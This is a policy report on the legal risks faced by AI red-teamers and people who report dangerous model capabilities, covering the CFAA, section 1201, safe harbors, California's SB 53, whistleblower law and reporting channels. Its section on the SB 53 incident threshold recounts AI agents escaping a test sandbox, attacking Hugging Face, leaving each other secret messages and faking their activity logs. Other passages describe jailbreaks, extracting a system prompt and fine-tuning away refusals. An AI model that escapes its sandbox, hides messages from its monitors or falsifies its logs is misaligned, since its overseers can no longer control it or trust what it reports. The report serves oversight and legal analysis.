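To open an account with an AI company, a user must accept its terms of service, which list forbidden uses. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers. They found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking and other ways of bypassing safeguards. The developers often expressed support for outside research without making clear when it was exempt from these prohibitions.

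Breaking these terms is not in itself a crime. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to win much in damages if the testing caused it no loss.

Longpre and his co-authors knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect them. In the one public case, the image generator company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he reported that its images plagiarized existing works. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

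An account ban does the most damage to people who need the account for other work. In informal discussions, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that this risk led some of them to study milder problems or to share findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues did not hear from anyone who had already given up, so the discussions cannot establish how common the problem is. Enforcement also varies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes one team that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiments partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. The same team tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble.

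A researcher who reports a jailbreak also tells the company which account broke its rules. Unless the company has promised not to act against the researcher, it could use the report as evidence of the violation.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets victims sue if they have suffered certain losses. Because a chatbot runs on its developer's computers, sending a prompt the developer forbids might seem to count as unauthorized access.

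A researcher who uses a valid account to ask an AI model a question that the provider's terms forbid probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a license-plate database in return for money, misusing a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The researcher's position is similar to the sergeant's. However, the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

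The risk is greater for a researcher who returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An automated suspension notice is less formal than a lawyer's letter, but a researcher who opens a new account after receiving such a notice cannot easily claim to have permission.

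In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. They must also try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

This definition fits some kinds of AI testing better than others. A jailbreak that defeats a chatbot's safeguards is plausibly a security flaw, but a model's ability to explain how to grow a virus may not be, since nothing is wrong with the computer. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI,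 but still had no guidance in January 2026.

Researchers also risk private lawsuits, because the policy does not stop companies from suing. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. The episode shows that a developer may describe unwelcome prompting as hacking, although OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a safety researcher.

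### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 bans breaking or bypassing the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Copyright may protect some of the software in an AI system, so researchers feared that bypassing the system's safeguards would violate the section.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years, according to the Library of Congress's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Security research already has an exemption, but it covers only research on lawfully acquired devices or testing with the owner's permission.

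In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported the petition and asked the office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would cover many kinds of harmful output. The opponents included organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption would extend to disc players that contain AI.

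In October 2024, the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that the researchers' usual methods probably did not violate section 1201, so the section was not what hindered their work.

- New accounts. A banned researcher who signs up again gives the system a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention.
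- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Software that waits between requests is complying with the limit, and changing internet addresses does not appear to be circumvention either.
- Jailbreak prompts. The system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt, and safeguards that let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts do not control access in the sense the statute requires.
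- Fine-tuning, or further training, which can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, partly because even harmless fine-tuning can undo it by accident.

The Register added that companies could keep banning researchers whatever she decided. She quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. The petition's supporters had not identified any project that researchers abandoned because of section 1201. She also worried that an exemption would imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

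NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported this one. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract them would be circumvention. The disagreement matters little to researchers studying what a model can do rather than how its developer instructed it.

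The refusal still helps researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak could cite the Register's reasoning. But a court could disagree with the Register, and breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

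In the current round of exemption requests, petitioners had until August 24, 2026, to file, and supporters must submit evidence by December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but its overview does not name most of them, so it is unclear whether any of them covers AI research. New exemptions would take effect in October 2027. The Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research.

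### A model on the researcher's own machine

A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home avoids most of these problems. They don't need an account that a company could close, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues give for the popularity of Meta's Llama models among testers. The CFAA does not stop people from using their own computers. Section 1201 seldom matters either, because an ordinary open-weight model has no lock on it once downloaded. The Register found no example of section 1201 hindering research on open models, and her view of fine-tuning suggests that removing a model's safeguards would not be circumvention.

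If the hobbyist instead runs a copy of the model on a rented server, the hosting company's terms apply, and the company can close the account. The CFAA applies again if the test reaches someone else's computer. To find out whether a model can break into a water utility, the hobbyist could build a copy of the utility's control system on a spare machine. Directing the model at the real utility would be the kind of intrusion that Congress wrote the CFAA to punish.

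Most downloaded models also come with a license. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, which does not restrict what people use the model for. Meta's license for Llama 2 incorporates a policy against weapons-related uses, which might include testing whether the model helps with weapons. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta reserves the right to revoke access even to this open model, and that the license ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A researcher who kept running the model without a license might infringe Meta's copyright in the weights, though the U.S. Copyright Office considers it unsettled whether such a copyright exists.

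Meta cannot see what happens on a hobbyist's laptop, so it would probably learn of a breach only if the hobbyist reported or published the finding. For open-weight models, the content of the model's answer usually creates more legal risk than the test itself.

### The safe harbor proposed in 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments, a legal safe harbor and a technical one.

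Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research into any flaw, including outputs that its usage policy forbids. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, give up claims under section 1201 and waive conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time, so researchers had to trust each company to judge fairly even when their findings embarrassed it.

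The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. This is harder, because a researcher and someone planning a poisoning may send the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access keys that the company could trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and reinstate genuine researchers. A hobbyist without an institution could use the appeal but would be locked out until it was decided.

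More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month calling for these protections. According to a summary by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which supported the letter, it argued that the public needs independent evaluation to hold companies accountable, that company policies can discourage such evaluation, and that companies should offer basic protections and more equitable access.

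Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Anthropic later started its bounty for universal jailbreaks. Cohere permits adversarial attacks on its models if testers appropriately disclose what they find, but makes no explicit legal promise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

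Anthropic's disclosure policy shows how uncertain the remaining protection can be. CyberScoop reports that the policy defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, using only the actions needed to prove it exists. Because jailbreaks fall outside the policy's main scope, researchers who email them to Anthropic, as the company asks, cannot be sure of the same protection.

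### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

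HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, lists the kinds of testing covered, including probing a model's behavior and bypassing its safety measures. It defines good-faith security research in almost the same words as the Justice Department, and gives extortion as an example of bad faith. Under the guide, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practices. The guide does not name anyone to settle the dispute or mention a promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

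HackerOne named no adopters at the launch and does not appear to have published a list since. Its announcement mentions Anthropic and the Defense Department as customers, which does not mean either has adopted the AI safe harbor. New programs receive HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves. Researchers can check whether a program has adopted it by looking for a badge on the program's page. The AI safe harbor does not change which systems and findings a program accepts, so it may do little for a researcher whose finding is excluded.

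HackerOne's promise also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it probably leaves out a copy of a model on a hobbyist's laptop. The 2024 proposal had a similar focus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes the proposal's company commitments as designed for research on proprietary models.

### What a company cannot promise

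A company can give up its own right to sue, but prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor protects researchers only from civil liability. The safe harbor could still help in some criminal cases, because the CFAA punishes access without authorization, and written permission from the computer's owner undermines that charge. Permission makes no difference under some other laws, such as those on nuclear secrets or child abuse images.

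The Justice Department could extend its 2022 policy to cover more AI research, which would reduce the risk of federal charges. But the department could withdraw the extension, and state and foreign prosecutors would not have to follow it. Longpre and colleagues therefore think that guaranteeing protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

A developer's promise not to sue also doesn't stop other companies from suing. Suppose a bank builds a developer's model into its customer app. The developer may welcome tests, but the app runs on the bank's systems under the bank's terms. If the bank sued, the developer could confirm that it had authorized the research, but it could not make the bank drop the case. HackerOne raised a similar problem with the Copyright Office, noting that a developer may invite research while the companies running separate copies of its system do not.

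### Proposals for Congress

In June 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The paper proposes that Congress expand the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect research on social media, by extending its safe harbor to generative AI platforms and requiring those platforms to share data with researchers.

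They also drafted an amendment to a bug bounty that Congress had already ordered the Defense Department to create for AI models it was integrating into its operations. The bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, and the amendment would add "unsafe model behaviors". They also called for a way to report flaws in AI models, which they described as "a kind of help-line for AI systems".

Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. In the 2025 brief, the researchers urged policymakers to mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them, noting that the European Union already requires protections for research on social media.

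Congress does not appear to have enacted either 2024 proposal, and both would have left gaps. The Pentagon's bounty would have covered only models the department uses, and the safe harbor for online platforms would not have helped a hobbyist whose downloaded model had a restrictive license.

### People who only pretend to be researchers

The main objection to a safe harbor is that someone who wants a weapon could claim to be testing the model. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too broad. A hostile government may not need a safe harbor, but a lone amateur might benefit from one if the company would otherwise suspend their account before the model had given them complete instructions for the weapon.

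The legal safe harbor adds little to this danger. A poisoner already risks worse penalties than a lawsuit for breaching terms of service, and would not qualify for protection anyway. The safe harbor covers only researchers who follow the disclosure rules and can justify their conduct afterward, and someone who collected weapon instructions and told nobody could not meet those conditions. These rules answer objections to the technical safe harbor less well, because if a company leaves a suspicious account open, the user may obtain the instructions before anyone reviews the case.

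Prior registration deals with this problem better. If a university or nonprofit has vetted certain researchers, the company can relax its controls for them and leave them in place for everyone else. But a capable hobbyist may have no institution to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might approve only a few partners or exclude those that criticize them. They suggest letting the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power, help choose the partners.

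Companies can also limit what testers elicit or keep. The 2024 proposal requires researchers who come across other people's private data to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. A company could apply the same rule to weapon instructions. The tester would stop once the model began to give serious help, then direct staff to the conversation in the company's logs. This would reduce the harm from careless testers, but a partial answer might not show whether the model could guide a novice through the whole process. Registered specialists could continue the test under stricter supervision.

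A sensible compromise would give legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, but protect only registered testers from account suspension. The chemist who reported the toxin prompt might still lose access temporarily, but could appeal and would not have to fear a lawsuit from the company.

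## Statutes in force: who may report to government, and who is protected

A safe harbor keeps a company from suing a researcher, but it does not give the researcher anyone in government to report to. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the state, and has let members of the public report them too. New York will open a similar channel in January 2027. Both states define an incident so narrowly that a dangerous capability will seldom qualify before it has hurt someone.

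### California's portal

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The web page of its cybersecurity branch, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Outsiders can use it without an invitation, a contract or a nondisclosure agreement.

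Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The act does not list the reporter's name, but it does not guarantee outsiders anonymity either, and the portal could include a field for it.

Cal OES must review the reports that developers send, but it only "may review" those from the public. The act sets no deadline for answering a member of the public and requires no acknowledgment, so an outsider could hear nothing back, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI. The office and the state's attorney general may forward incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature or other state agencies, so a warning might reach a federal weapons expert, but only if someone decides to pass it on.

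Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) lists this exemption as one way the act falls short of full public visibility. The exemption is an advantage for a report about weapons, but it does not guarantee careful handling inside the government. The act requires Cal OES to limit access to people with a specific need to know, but only for reports about developers' internal use of their models. That requirement may not cover a transcript from a downloaded model, which is a good reason to leave weapon instructions out of the first message.

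There are no official figures yet on how many people have used the portal. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, and none is listed as filed, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The report's figures will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so they may omit outsiders' warnings that the office does not review or that fall outside the definition of such an incident.

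### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and recognizes four kinds.

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

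A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including the developer's later modifications. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

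Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds require actual harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon may pose a catastrophic risk from the day it is released, but there is no incident to report until that risk results in harm. Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is harmed, and it concerns deception rather than dangerous capabilities.

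The act's definition of catastrophic risk fits cyber capabilities even less well. Its cyber category covers attacks that a model carries out without human oversight, so it would not cover a chatbot that helps a person plan a cyberattack on a water utility, however good the plan. The act also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion is sensible, but it requires the finder to know what is already public.

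California officials have so far read the definition narrowly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

That reading is defensible, but others are possible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. They thought the hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial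 damage. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Their report makes deception easier to argue, but it came after the hearing.

If an actual attack on another company did not qualify, a transcript of a model explaining how to make a weapon almost certainly would not either. Arnold and Llerena think such laws should cover information likely to change governments' understanding of the risks, including unexpected signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities. They were writing about developers' duties, but the change would also help outsiders if the public portal used the same definition.

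California's rules may change. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering new safety rules, which revive parts of a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024. On November 18, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An order from the governor cannot change how the statute defines an incident. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers the act covers.

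### A biologist with a foreign model

Suppose a biologist at a California university downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The model gives detailed and apparently competent advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. As far as the biologist knows, nobody has acted on the advice.

SB 53's definitions make no exception for foreign developers or open weights, but the model may have been trained with too little computation to be covered. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which puts V3 at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer models may use far more, but the biologist often cannot find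 out how much, because developers do not have to publish the figures needed for the calculation.

If the model is large enough, its advice could well create a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The biologist would have to believe that the help is at an expert level, that similar help is not already available elsewhere, and that it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even then, the risk is not a critical safety incident because it has not caused harm, and the developer has no duty to report it.

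The biologist can still use the portal. The act penalizes large developers that fail to report, by up to $1 million per violation, but it has no penalty for a member of the public whose honest report falls outside the definition. In a careful report, the biologist would state that no harm has occurred, identify the exact copy of the model, describe the type of help without reproducing it, and ask where to send the evidence. Cal OES could forward the report to a federal agency or decide not to review it. No outsider appears to have publicly described what happens after sending a report.

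### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, the office must create a way for a developer "or a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, giving the same four pieces of information that California requires.

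New York shares California's definition of an incident, so the biologist's finding would not qualify there, for the same reason. Developers will have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. The law covers frontier models developed or operated in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It is unclear whether a foreign model counts as operated in New York when a researcher there runs it on a laptop. The law's exemption for academic research relieves universities of developers' duties but does not protect a professor who reports someone else's model.

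The New York office's power to make rules might allow it to explain how it will handle warnings that fall short of an incident. Cal OES has a much narrower power, to accept compliance with equivalent federal standards in place of its own.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026, a year after California and New York passed theirs, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. Arnold and Llerena report that it requires developers to report critical safety incidents and defines them exactly as the other two states do. The answer for someone who has found a dangerous capability but has no harm to report is therefore the same in all three states. An outsider with evidence of an actual incident would still need to check when the Illinois duties begin and whether the law gives the public a way to submit reports.

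Arnold and Llerena also criticize the limits that some state laws place on sharing developers' assessments of their internal models with other governments. They argue that the federal government will usually lead on national security and that information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency. The same is true of an outsider's report about a pathogen, because a state emergency office may have nobody qualified to judge it.

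### Federal, British and European contacts

An outsider can approach the federal government directly, but the best-known routes serve other purposes. According to the survey of reporting systems, CISA's form is for security incidents. When the Commerce Department reorganized its AI center in 2025, it described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. That role suits a developer with a model to test, but it is unclear whether the center would open a case based on a graduate student's report.

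The FBI takes tips from anyone about federal crimes and threats to national security, and its field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction. The FBI is the obvious choice for a finder who has seen someone trying to use a model to build a weapon. If the report is about a model alone, agents have no suspect and perhaps no crime to investigate. They might still pass it to colleagues who study such weapons, but there is no guarantee.

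Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, so its staff could judge a report better than most officials. However, this work does not commit the institute to accepting reports from outside researchers. A researcher should first ask whether it will accept the report and how to send it. That first message should not include any of the material, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act may apply to it.

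European Union law comes closest to covering a capability before it does harm. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with CBRN weapons. This duty covers open-weight models and applies to foreign providers that put a model on the European market. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate models trained with less. If the Chinese developer had released its model in Europe without checking whether it helped with pathogens, the biologist could present the finding as evidence of a breach.

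The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches and answer the office's questions anonymously. The Commission built it mainly for people with a professional connection to a provider, so it is uncertain how the office would treat a report from a biologist who had only downloaded the model, and even less certain how it would treat one from a hobbyist.

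The AI Act also allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the European level, even if there has been no breach. An outsider cannot issue such an alert but could take the evidence to a panel member.

### Protection from an employer

Whistleblower laws are designed mainly for people inside companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a form of employment law. They stop an employer from firing or otherwise punishing a worker for certain disclosures, so they are of little use to a hobbyist who downloaded a developer's model but never worked for the developer.

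SB 53 treats employees and outsiders differently. Suppose a member of a developer's safety team finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a pathogen, and the company plans to release it anyway. The employee may tell the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. An outsider who made the same discovery after release would have only a portal for reporting incidents.

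The law strongly protects the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

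However, the act protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who discovers such a risk does not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluation providers are also not protected from retaliation, so a developer could end a testing firm's contract after an unwelcome report without violating these provisions.

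A covered employee may safely disclose a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, but this list also omits Cal OES. California's general whistleblower law may protect some reports to Cal OES, and it covers engineers on other teams. But it protects reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a model with a dangerous capability may not be illegal.

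New York left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act, but Wilson and colleagues explain that the state's general whistleblower law already covers disclosures of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. An AI company employee in New York may therefore have a stronger whistleblower claim than a California engineer outside the safety team, although neither state's courts appear to have tested such a claim about a model's capabilities.

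When Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025, federal law had no dedicated protection for AI employees, although workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety had their own statutes. AI employees had to fit their concerns under other laws. In July 2024, for example, some at OpenAI complained to securities regulators about the company's nondisclosure terms. Forty-four states recognize a public policy exception to an employer's power to dismiss staff, but courts have required the employee to identify a specific statutory violation.

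The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even when no law has been broken. That would cover many contracted testers. It was still a bill when Wilson and colleagues urged Congress to pass it. In September 2026, Mission Local reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, but a narrower measure like this one could have passed without changing that, so its status is worth checking before relying on it.

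Retaliation complaints can take years to investigate, even under a good statute. Aviation workers have had whistleblower protection for more than two decades, yet the federal investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing employee, took nearly four years. Wilson and colleagues propose letting AI employees take a case to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days.

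The table compares the main channels and protections as they apply to someone who has found a dangerous capability.

| Channel | Open to outsiders | Covers a capability before harm | Legal protection | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES portal, SB 53 | Yes | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | None for outsiders | Confidential; anonymity not promised |
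| New York office, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Same definition as California | None in the act | Not yet known |
| Attorney general or federal authority, SB 53 | Protects covered employees only | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Bars retaliation by the developer | Only guaranteed in large developers' internal process |
| EU AI Office tool | Mainly for people who work with a provider | Yes, as evidence of a breach | EU directive, if the finding is work-related | Yes |
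| FBI tips | Yes | Best suited to crimes and threats | None specific to AI findings | Possible |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Yes | Would bar retaliation | Depends on the recipient |

### What an academic or hobbyist can use

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader than the American laws. It protects people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context". This covers contractors, volunteers, trainees and job applicants as well as staff. The AI Act scheduled this protection to extend to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. The directive also protects people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they report properly and have reasonable grounds to think the report is necessary to reveal a breach. It does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the information.

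An academic in Europe might qualify for protection under the directive, which covers people who acquire information through work activities in which they could suffer retaliation for reporting it. A biologist who tests models for a university meets the first condition. The second is harder to judge because the developer does not employ the biologist, but a university that depends on the developer's grants might punish a researcher for embarrassing the developer. The biologist would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had breached the AI Act, since a dangerous capability is not necessarily a breach. A hobbyist testing models at home would probably fail the first condition. No court appears to have decided how the test applies to independent AI research.

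In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals whether or not they have an employer. They may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade secret law, provided they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This could help a bounty participant who learned something confidential about a developer's safeguards. It would do little for a researcher who found a dangerous capability in a downloaded model, because they may have no trade secret to disclose and no violation to report.

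SB 53 does not stop a developer from closing an outsider's account, threatening to sue them or complaining to their university after they use the state's portal. California could fix this by barring developers from punishing anyone for a good-faith report to the state, which would not require treating every outsider as an employee.

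## Proposals for a body to receive reports

Several groups have designed an office that would accept warnings about what a model can do and pass them to people able to respond before anyone is hurt. The most detailed design is *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a June 2024 memo in which Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee asked Congress to create and fund such an office. The memo condenses their longer research report, which called the process coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the structure from software security, where a coordinator works toward a patch and a public notice. The office they proposed would instead try to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes publicly known.

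### What 66 experts found missing

The researchers developed the design mainly through interviews. They consulted 66 people from governments, AI companies, testing organizations, think tanks and universities, and revised the plan in response to their criticism. Seven attended a pilot workshop. The researchers then switched to individual conversations, which busy officials could fit in more easily. Interviews are a good way to learn what agencies and companies would tolerate, but they cannot show that the system would work, and nobody appears to have tried it.

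Many interviewees independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. This vagueness may lead companies to report everything if they fear a penalty for not reporting, or nothing if they are unsure whether the law protects a particular report. The researchers also identified four gaps in the American system.

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous capabilities may miss important risks, often cannot be transferred from one company's model to another's, and come with no agreement on which results should cause alarm.
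- **Reporting.** Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets, and employees about retaliation. Anyone might fear prosecution if a model has worked out classified information, or if checking its answer would itself be a crime. Independent researchers have no obvious place to send a voluntary report.
- **Coordination.** No agency has the task of collecting reports and distributing them, or the staff to do it.
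- **Defense.** Some threats have no clear owner in the government, especially models that act autonomously or deceive people.

The proposal deals mostly with the last three. The researchers wanted Congress to pay for more government testing, but they assumed the tests would improve. If the tests stay poor, a coordinator could pass reports along efficiently without anyone knowing which ones matter.

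### From finder to defender

An independent researcher who found a dangerous capability would report it to both the model's developer and the coordinator. The coordinator would decide which kind of threat the report concerns and send it to the standing working group for that threat, made up of agencies, companies and outside experts. Because the whole group would receive the report at once, no agency would have to work out who else needed to see it. The proposal includes a suggested lead for each group.

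| Threat | Suggested lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
| Models acting autonomously | The coordinator itself |

The president and the National Security Council would take over if a threat could kill hundreds of people or more.

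To show how this might work, the researchers imagined a company that discovers, partway through training, that its model can break into critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find weaknesses in power grids and other systems, and work to get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar skills, but its attacks achieve little.

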